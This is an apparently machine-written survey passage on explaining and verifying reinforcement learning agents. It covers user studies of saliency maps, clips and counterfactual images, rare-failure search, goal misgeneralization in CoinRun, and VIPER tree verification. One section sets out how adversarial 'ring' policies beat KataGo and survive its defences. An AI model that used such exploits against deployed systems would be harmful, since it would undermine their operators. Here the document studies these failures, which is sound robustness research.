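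*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined HIGHLIGHTS clips of Pac-Man with saliency maps, which can be added to a finished agent. According to *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, adding the maps was no better than showing the clips alone, and participants reached only 37% of the maximum score.

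The saliency maps themselves may be part of the problem. When Huber and colleagues (2021) randomized the network's layers, they found that the maps did not sufficiently reflect the last layers and could not distinguish between actions, so a person could not learn from them why the agent went left and not right. Puri and colleagues concluded from their own chess study that people found SARFA's maps easier to interpret than those from older methods, so the choice of saliency method may matter.

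### Pictures of what would change the agent's mind

The 2023 study tested *counterfactual images*, which show how a screen would have to change for the agent to choose a different action. For example, if removing a ghost would make Pac-Man go straight instead of taking a detour, the ghost explains the detour. To generate these images, a network learns to turn screens where the agent takes one action into screens where it takes another, while changing as little as possible.

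Huber and colleagues (2023) trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, so that one focused on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on staying away from ghosts. People saw five important moments for each agent and could score one point per agent by naming the objects that mattered most to it. One group saw no counterfactual images, a second saw images made by an older method, and a third saw images made by the new method. A counterfactual image is *valid* if it makes the agent take the stated action.

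| Group | People analysed | Valid images | Average score (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | – | 0.80 |
| Older method | 28 | 20–28% | 1.18 |
| New method | 23 | 46–59% | 1.65 |

People who saw the new method's counterfactual images scored clearly higher than those who saw none (p = 0.001). The group shown the older method's images also scored higher than the group without images, although Huber and colleagues had expected that method to mislead people because at least 72% of its images failed to change the agent's action as stated. Perhaps the images drew attention to the right objects even when the altered screens were wrong. A better score on this task does not show that the explanations were true.

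Exclusions also made the groups less comparable. Each began with 30 people, and the analysis left out seven from the new method's group, two from the older method's and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual image, which could not apply to the control group. The people who remained in the new method's group may therefore have been more diligent. They also had the most favourable attitude towards AI.

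### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In the same experiment, people who saw the older method's images understood the agents better than people who saw no counterfactuals, but they were less satisfied, with an average rating of 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77. The new method roughly doubled the understanding score without raising satisfaction. Some people complained about visual flaws in the images, and working through extra pictures takes effort.

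Septon and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Pac-Man. People who saw reward bars gave much better answers than people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS clips. But average ratings were nearly the same whether people saw reward bars, clips or both, ranging from 5.34 to 5.39 out of 7, so ratings alone would not have shown the difference.

### Choosing an agent for a job

The evidence that clips help people choose an agent comes mainly from the two original HIGHLIGHTS experiments, which had 40 and 48 participants. Each participant made nine choices between pairs of Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. Participants did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones.

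Those agents differed mainly in skill, whereas the three agents in the 2023 study had different strengths. People had to decide which would score more points and which would survive longer. Counterfactual images had helped people understand what the agents valued, but they did not help with these decisions. According to Huber and colleagues, people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts. People therefore need to understand the game as well as an agent's strategy to judge the agent.

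This task was also meant to measure trust. It shows whether people prefer the right agent, but not whether they would overrule that agent when it makes a mistake.

### Finding a fault

The agent that Anderson and colleagues trained had an unintended flaw. It predicted large penalties for harming friendly units, even when it attacked enemies. During training, its random moves had sometimes hit friendly units, and its Q-values still accounted for such moves after they had stopped. Eight people noticed the flaw, all of them among the roughly half of the 124 participants who saw reward bars. About seven in eight of the people who saw the bars did not mention it.

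In an earlier study by Olson and colleagues, described in the 2023 paper, counterfactual images also helped people find a fault planted in an agent. Participants could tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see a particular object, because the images never changed that object for the faulty agent.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people request specific clips, such as those of a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system translates the request into a logical formula and searches recorded runs for matches. In a first study, with 40 people recruited online, about 90% chose the right answer on four of six questions about reading and writing requests. This shows that people could use the system, but not that they learned about the agent from it.

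In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to work out what made a simulated car start trying to crash. The trigger was the car being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Eight students used requests and five watched up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of requests would occur by chance about 32% of the time.

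Amitai and colleagues also report that the students who made requests improved their answers, while the others' answers got worse. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Before using the tools for this task, students could list several guesses and earn 2 points if the right trigger was among them. Their final answer had to be a single guess, worth 0, 1 or 3 points. Four of the five students with clips had included the right trigger at the start, compared with two of the eight with requests, so the clip group's scores had more room to fall.

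The students' comments give a clearer reason why requests might help. One student who watched clips said that even 100 more would be useless "because I need to refute". Crashes after the suspected trigger can support a guess, but testing it also requires clips where the trigger occurs without a crash. Even with requests, one student became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

### Teams of agents

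Agents' behavior is harder to explain when several agents each follow their own policy and see only part of the environment. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarize the behavior of such a team in a diagram whose arrows show which tasks must come before others. For their user study, they turned the diagrams into a table of which agents do which tasks and a list of rules about task order. The baseline was a separate flowchart for each agent.

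Twenty people tried both formats. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Before rating the two formats, they learned their scores, but they rated the new summaries clearly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

In a second study, 21 people used written answers to questions such as "When do the agents complete this task?" to predict the team's behaviour. They predicted it much better with answers from the new method, which also include conditions that *may* be necessary, than with answers from an older method adapted to teams. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities.

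Both studies compared the new method with a baseline that Boggess and colleagues had adapted from work on single agents. That baseline does not model cooperation or uncertainty about the order of tasks, and some questions depended on these. Neither study had a group without explanations, so we don't know whether the baseline helped or confused people.

### Which pictures have helped with what

A dash in the table means that none of the studies above tested that combination.

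| Picture | Understanding what the agent values | Predicting its next action | Choosing an agent | Finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Helped alongside reward bars, but added nothing to clips | No consistent benefit | Helped with a planted hint | – |
| Selected clips | Helped in Pac-Man, not in driving | – | Helped when agents differed in skill | 1 of 5 people succeeded |
| Reward bars | Helped | No consistent benefit | – | Eight people noticed a real flaw |
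| Counterfactual images | Helped | – | No benefit | Helped with a planted fault |
| Clips on request | – | – | – | 4 of 8 people succeeded |

The table has no row for maps of activations, maps of policies or return surfaces, because none of these experiments tested those methods. The earlier studies of Racetrack glyphs and clusters in Procgen games involved people, but neither had a comparison group that worked without the pictures. Nearly all the evidence also comes from simple games and driving simulators, and from people who had first seen the agent less than two hours before.

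### A study that could settle the matter

Suppose someone wanted to repeat the survey by Greydanus and colleagues in a way that could show whether saliency maps help people recognize an unreliable agent. The study would need at least the following:

1. *A control group.* One group watches plain video for as long as the others watch video with maps. If people learn whether their answers were right, every group should learn this. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did so by showing its control group the correct answer without an explanation. It also gave another group a heatmap of the agent's values, which tests whether a new method is better than a simple picture.

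2. *A group with misleading maps.* These could come from a different agent or from a network with random weights. If this group does as well as the one with correct maps, the information in the maps is not what helps. If it does worse than the control group but is just as satisfied, people are believing pictures that they should doubt.

3. *Unseen situations.* People study the agent in one set of situations and answer questions about another. Some of these should be situations where the agent does something a newcomer would not expect.

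4. *Real faults.* The agents should have faults that arose in training and that the researchers have confirmed by intervention. Sound agents belong in the set too, so that the study can count false alarms.

5. *A sample-size calculation.* To detect a difference between shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two separate groups, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about

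$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For proportions of 11 of 31 and 18 of 31, this calculation gives 73 people per group, or 219 for three groups. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many people. The 2023 counterfactual study did calculate its sample size. It assumed a fairly large effect and arrived at 28 people per group, but exclusions left one group with 23.

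6. *Separate results for experts and novices.* Anderson and colleagues excluded people with training in AI, while Amitai and colleagues recruited only graduate students with some of it for their fault-finding study. The extra detail that overwhelmed newcomers might be exactly what a developer needs. Testing both kinds of people with the same power would double the total to 438.

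## Using pictures when a decision has to be verified

The people in these studies only had to understand an agent. An engineer who has to decide whether a policy may control a real machine also needs to know what it will do in situations nobody has watched. There are three claims to keep apart, because each needs different evidence:

- *The agent acted well in the states shown.* A recording is enough, along with a definition of acting well.
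- *The agent fails rarely.* This needs a count of failures over many independent runs, drawn at random from the conditions in which the agent will work.
- *The agent never fails within a stated set of states.* This needs verification, which means checking every state in the set or finding a proof that covers them all.

Most pictures of agents come from a limited number of recorded states, so by themselves they support only the claim about the states shown.

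### What 120,000 frames can show

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zahavy and colleagues drew their Atari maps from 120,000 states. If someone checked that many independent states and found no bad action, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 40,000. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would make 100 million in under four months, and that failure rate would mean 2,500 failures among them.

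Frames from the same game are not independent, however. If the 120,000 frames come from 100 episodes, it is safer to count episodes than frames. The upper bound is then a failure in about 3% of episodes, or one in 34.

The formula also assumes that the test conditions match those the agent will face in use, and that nobody has tuned the agent on the test episodes. An engineer who fixes a failure found in those episodes and then reruns them no longer has a fresh sample.

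### Searching for rare falls

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how easily ordinary testing misses failures. They trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, starting from random standing poses. The median agent of the five fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Someone who watched 100 episodes would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a fall. Even 300,000 random episodes, more than the training used, would leave a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

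Their alternative uses the agent's own history:

1. During training, record each starting pose, the stage of training and whether the agent fell.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of a fall from the pose and the stage. Early versions of the agent fall often, so there are plenty of examples.
3. Draw many random poses and run the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. Repeat with new poses until it falls.

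Using a trained predictor, the search found a fall by the humanoid after a median of 33 episodes. The expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For a simulated racing car, the search found a crash after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

A failure found this way doesn't show how common failures are, because the search favours dangerous starts. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each test episode a weight:

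$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise, $p(x_t)$ is how likely the start $x_t$ is in normal use, and $q(x_t)$ is how likely the tester is to choose it. Suppose 1% of poses are awkward, and the agent falls when started from 1 in 1,000 of these and never when started from the others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random episodes would probably show no falls. If all 10,000 start from awkward poses, about 10 end in a fall. Each fall has a weight of 0.01, so the estimated failure rate is about 10 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

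The example works only because the other poses are safe. A tester who is unsure of that must give every pose some chance of being selected. With this precaution, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

Another experiment compared random testing with the weighted method for picking the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing left 36 agents that had never failed and no way to choose between them. The weighted method selected an agent over three times as reliable as random testing's choice.

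The main weakness is that the method assumes the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its earlier versions. If training introduces a new kind of failure near the end, the predictor may assign it a low risk. The search also covers only the kinds of starting conditions that the agent trained on.

The predictor is also the value function of an imaginary opponent that gets a reward of 1 whenever the agent fails, so we can draw it over the starting states like any other value map. Using it to choose which clips to watch also works better than choosing at random.

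### Levels where the coin has moved

An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call *goal misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on the usual version of CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and then put the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

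Clips of the changed levels can also mislead, because an agent that runs right often touches the coin by accident. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only cycled through moving right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.50%.

Testing the agent on more ordinary levels would not reveal this fault, because running right and fetching the coin lead to the same place in all of them. For the same reason, the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found in a CoinRun agent's value estimate doesn't show that the agent would turn back for a coin. The policy and the critic, which produces the value estimate, can even learn different things. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value a location, so a value map would have suggested the wrong explanation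 of the agent's moves.

An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze was then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training was always both yellow and a line, so video of the training levels could not have shown which feature the agent was following.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. However, both fixes depend on someone having thought to move the coin.

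### Go programs and rings of stones

Strong Go programs have a weakness that ordinary play hardly ever exposes. An opponent can let the program build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround and capture the whole ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacking program that won this way against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead, and the attack worked even when this search made up to 10 million visits to positions per move. A Go expert on the research team learned to carry out the attack by hand. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), amateurs easily beat the attacking program.

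Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added hand-made ring positions to its training, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues themselves put another version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. They then trained new attackers against the defended programs:

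| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

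The December 2023 network plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits per move. The two-stone attacker used 6% as much computing as its victim used in training, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5%. By May 2024, KataGo's training included positions from both attacks on the December network, but a new ring attack still won more than half its games.

The third defence was a different type of network, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, these attacks also work against five other strong programs. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. The defences did make attacks harder, and more search lowered the attackers' win rates. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how later versions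 would do.

A map drawn from a program's own games would probably contain few of these rings. HIGHLIGHTS could also miss them, because these programs incorrectly estimate how vulnerable a ring is.

In simpler games, we can compare an agent with the exact solution. Kong, Ram and Yu did this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* for Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players eat squares of a chocolate bar. Agents trained in the style of AlphaZero played both games strongly but did not always follow the best line of play. After extra training on the exact solution, they played perfectly in the test games on one size of Chomp board, but not in Connect Four.

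### How to verify a policy

Most systems have no table of solutions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how a proof can work without one. Its example is a simple version of Pong in which a ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen and the player moves a paddle along the bottom.

1. *Define the states.* Five numbers describe the game: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The proof covers every start with the ball in the upper half of a screen 30 wide and 20 high, moving vertically at a speed between 1 and 2.
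2. *Write down the dynamics.* These are formulas for the next state, given the current state and the action. The ball moves in straight lines, and a bounce reverses one part of its velocity.
3. *State the forbidden outcome.* The ball must never reach the bottom where there is no paddle.
4. *Write the policy as formulas too*, so that the action follows from the state.
5. *Look for a counterexample.* A program called a solver searches for a legal start from which the ball fails to return to the upper half within 40 steps. This is long enough for the slowest ball to cross the screen twice.

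If no counterexample exists, the agent never loses. Each return to the upper half puts the game back in a starting state that the proof covers, so the same argument applies again.

A thousand runs without a failure would leave some starting states untested, but the solver checks all of the infinitely many starting states at once. The proof still depends on the formulas, so it doesn't cover friction that slows the real ball but is missing from them, or behavior that the designers forgot to forbid.

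### Bounds and solvers for a network

Writing the policy as formulas is the hard part when it is a neural network. One approach is to push whole ranges of inputs through the network. Take an input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x+1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x), \qquad u = h_1 - h_2$$

The first unit lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output u must lie between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove a requirement that u never exceeds 1.5. The range is wide because the calculation treats the two units as if they could vary separately, when u is always exactly 1.

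Splitting the input range helps. For x between 0 and 0.5, one unit lies between 1 and 1.5 and the other between 0 and 0.5, so u is at most 1.5. The same limit holds for the other half of the range, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

The other approach is exact. Each unit of this kind is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output that is linear in its input. A solver can go through the combinations of on and off units, treating each as a set of linear equations and inequalities. Here both units are on over the whole range, so there is only one combination to check. But 100 units have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰), and each further step of the agent's behavior multiplies that number. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but this isn't guaranteed for a given network.

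### VIPER: proving things about a tree

Bastani and colleagues avoid the network by proving things about a decision tree trained to copy it. Their method, VIPER, builds the tree in rounds:

1. Fit a first tree to the network's recorded actions, as for any surrogate.
2. Run the tree, and label every state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there.
3. Add these examples to the collection, fit a new tree and repeat. Keep the best tree.

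The later rounds therefore include states that only the tree's mistakes lead to. VIPER also samples states in proportion to the gap in Q-value between the network's chosen action and the worst action. When the network picks the best action, this gap is the same score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. A state with Q-values (10, 9, 2) has a gap of 8, so VIPER gives it 40 times the weight of a state with (5, 4.9, 4.8), where the gap is 0.2.

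The weighting kept the trees small. For Atari Pong, with the ball and paddle described by numbers instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score. A version that counted all mistakes equally needed 7,967 nodes.

For the simple version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in testing, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Test games could easily have failed to reveal this, because fifty perfect games would bound the failure rate at only about 6%.

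Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. Adding one rule at the top of the tree fixed the problem, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. They ran the solver again on each version and proved that neither ever loses. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

The proof for CartPole is limited. A tree with just three nodes kept the pole up for the full 200 steps, but the proof, which took the solver 1.5 seconds, covers only the first ten steps and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation. In another version of the task, the tree and the network both got perfect scores, which required only that the pole not fall too far. Neither was *stable*, which would have meant that the system settles at its target.

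### When the proof also covers the network

The Pong proof applies only to the tree. The tree failed on a counterexample that the original network survived, so the two must have acted differently somewhere. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether other counterexamples exist for the network.

The simplest solution is to deploy the tree instead of the network. Otherwise, someone has to show that the two agree on every state the proof relies on. A binary tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, each assigning one action to a region of states, so they would have to prove 16 statements of the form "the network chooses left everywhere in this region." High fidelity on sampled states is not enough, because a single disagreement could lose the game.

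Each of these statements is easier to check because it concerns one decision instead of 40 in a row. Many would probably still be false, since a tree's straight boundaries rarely match a network's exactly. One would then have to prove that the network's action is also safe wherever the two differ, which is the hard problem again.

A solver may be able to verify a tree that is too large for a person to follow, so an unreadable policy can still be provably safe. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's deep trees give an explicit rule for every action, but that people can't work through the rules themselves.

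### How large a system can be

Bastani and colleagues also compared the two kinds of policy on Atari Pong. For five states, they measured how far the seven input numbers could change before the action changed. This took just under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network trained on the same seven numbers, it took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and was unfinished after an hour for the fifth. The results for the network were also less precise.

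These tests show only that an action stays the same under small changes, not that it is a good action. "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction", the paper that introduced VIPER, could not prove that the agent never loses at Atari Pong, because it had no formulas for the game's dynamics. VIPER also produced a 9,757-node tree for the simulated cheetah. The tree's return was 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but the paper did not verify the tree.

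In 2022, Groß and colleagues described full verification of a network's behaviour over all states as exceedingly hard. Most methods at that time checked single decisions, not sequences of them. Solvers and computers have improved since, so neither the hour-long timeout nor this description marks today's limit. But the number of cases still grows with the number of units and steps, so a proof about one decision of a large network is little evidence that anyone can verify a whole run.

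### What pictures add to a proof

A solver can check a property only after someone has written it down. Pictures are a good source of ideas for properties to check. If a saliency map is bright on the score display, an engineer can require that the action stay the same when only the displayed score changes. If the coin is beside a wall in every clip where the agent succeeds, the obvious next test is to move the coin away from the wall.

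When a proof fails, a picture can show why. For the simple Pong game, we could draw the ball's path and the paddle's position at each step, with the tree's chosen action beside them. A person would quickly see the paddle swinging back and forth. We should also replay the failing run in the full simulator, because a proof that uses approximate physics can produce a counterexample that never happens there. If the failure does happen in the simulator, that one run is enough to refute the claim that the tree never fails.

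Solvers usually return one counterexample at a time, and a thousand counterexamples may share a single cause or have several. Plotting the starting states that lead to failure by, say, the ball's horizontal position and velocity would show whether they all lie near the edge of the screen. State variables are safer axes than those of a t-SNE map, because t-SNE introduces distortions. Redrawing the plot after a repair shows which groups of failures have disappeared and whether new ones have appeared.

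Pictures are also useful for showing the results of *statistical model checking*, which runs the policy many times from a chosen start to estimate the probability of an outcome to a stated precision. TraceVis, the tool that Groß and colleagues extended with their glyphs, shows these results for Racetrack in an overview of the track. A user can see how likely the car is to reach the goal from each start, then open individual runs.

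To estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, a standard bound requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is 18,445 runs from each start. A track with 606 squares would need about 11 million runs, even if the car always starts at rest. Up to 30 of the 606 estimates could still be expected to fall outside their margins. To have 95% confidence in the whole map at once, we can divide δ by 606, which raises the requirement to about 50,500 runs per square.

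The map should also show untested starts in a separate colour, because smooth shading between tested points looks like evidence about starts that were never run.

### Errors that nobody specified

Groß and colleagues argue that visualization should be the core of certification, with formal methods alongside it. They want engineers to inspect the policy over the whole state space, especially at places such as sharp corners. In their view, a thorough search that finds no weaknesses gives grounds for confidence in the policy.

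It makes sense to involve people because a proof covers only the requirements someone wrote down, so it can miss bad behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. For example, the Racetrack policy left the car standing still in parts of the maze. A parked car never hits a wall, so the policy could be proved never to crash from those squares, but someone looking at the track would see the fault at once. They would also notice an agent running past a coin, which a proof would miss if the written requirement was only to reach the end of the level alive.

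But the argument supports using pictures to find faults much more than using them to rule faults out. People in the Racetrack study still gave wrong answers 16% of the time. Looking at each of the 73,326 states in its largest test for one second would take over 20 hours, and Racetrack is a small game. Groß and colleagues accept that inspecting every state is impossible in something like Go, though they expect many practical systems to have a few important dimensions, such as position and speed, that people can inspect.

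Human reviewers also have to start again whenever the policy changes. If a reviewer finds the parked car, the best response is to write a new requirement, such as reaching the goal within 100 steps, and add it to the automatic checks. Those checks will then test the next version of the policy even if the reviewer is away.

### Matching pictures to claims

| Picture | Strongest claim it supports by itself | Test to add |
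|---|---|---|
| Value or policy map, including glyphs | The network gives these outputs at the plotted states | Measure returns from those states, and prove bounds for the states between them |
| Map of activations | These sampled states have similar activations, if the full data confirm it | Change the game or the activations and see whether the action changes |
| Saliency map | The output is sensitive to this kind of change on this screen | Move, remove or recolour the object in the game |
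| Selected clips | The agent acted this way in these runs | Count failures in random independent runs, then search for rare ones |
| Graph of situations | The agent made these moves this often in the recorded runs | Start new runs from rare situations and under changed conditions |
| Diagram of a surrogate tree | The tree chooses these actions | Prove the property for the tree, then deploy it or prove that the network agrees |
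| Map of policies | These policies are similar by the chosen measure on the sampled states | Run them in rare, critical states |
| Return surface | Average return changes this way along the plotted directions | Count failures for the exact policy that will be used |
| Map of statistical model checking | From each tested start, the failure rate is below a stated bound with stated confidence | Test more starts and changed conditions |
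| Plot of counterexamples | The policy fails in these states of the model | Replay them in the full simulator, repair the policy and run the solver again |
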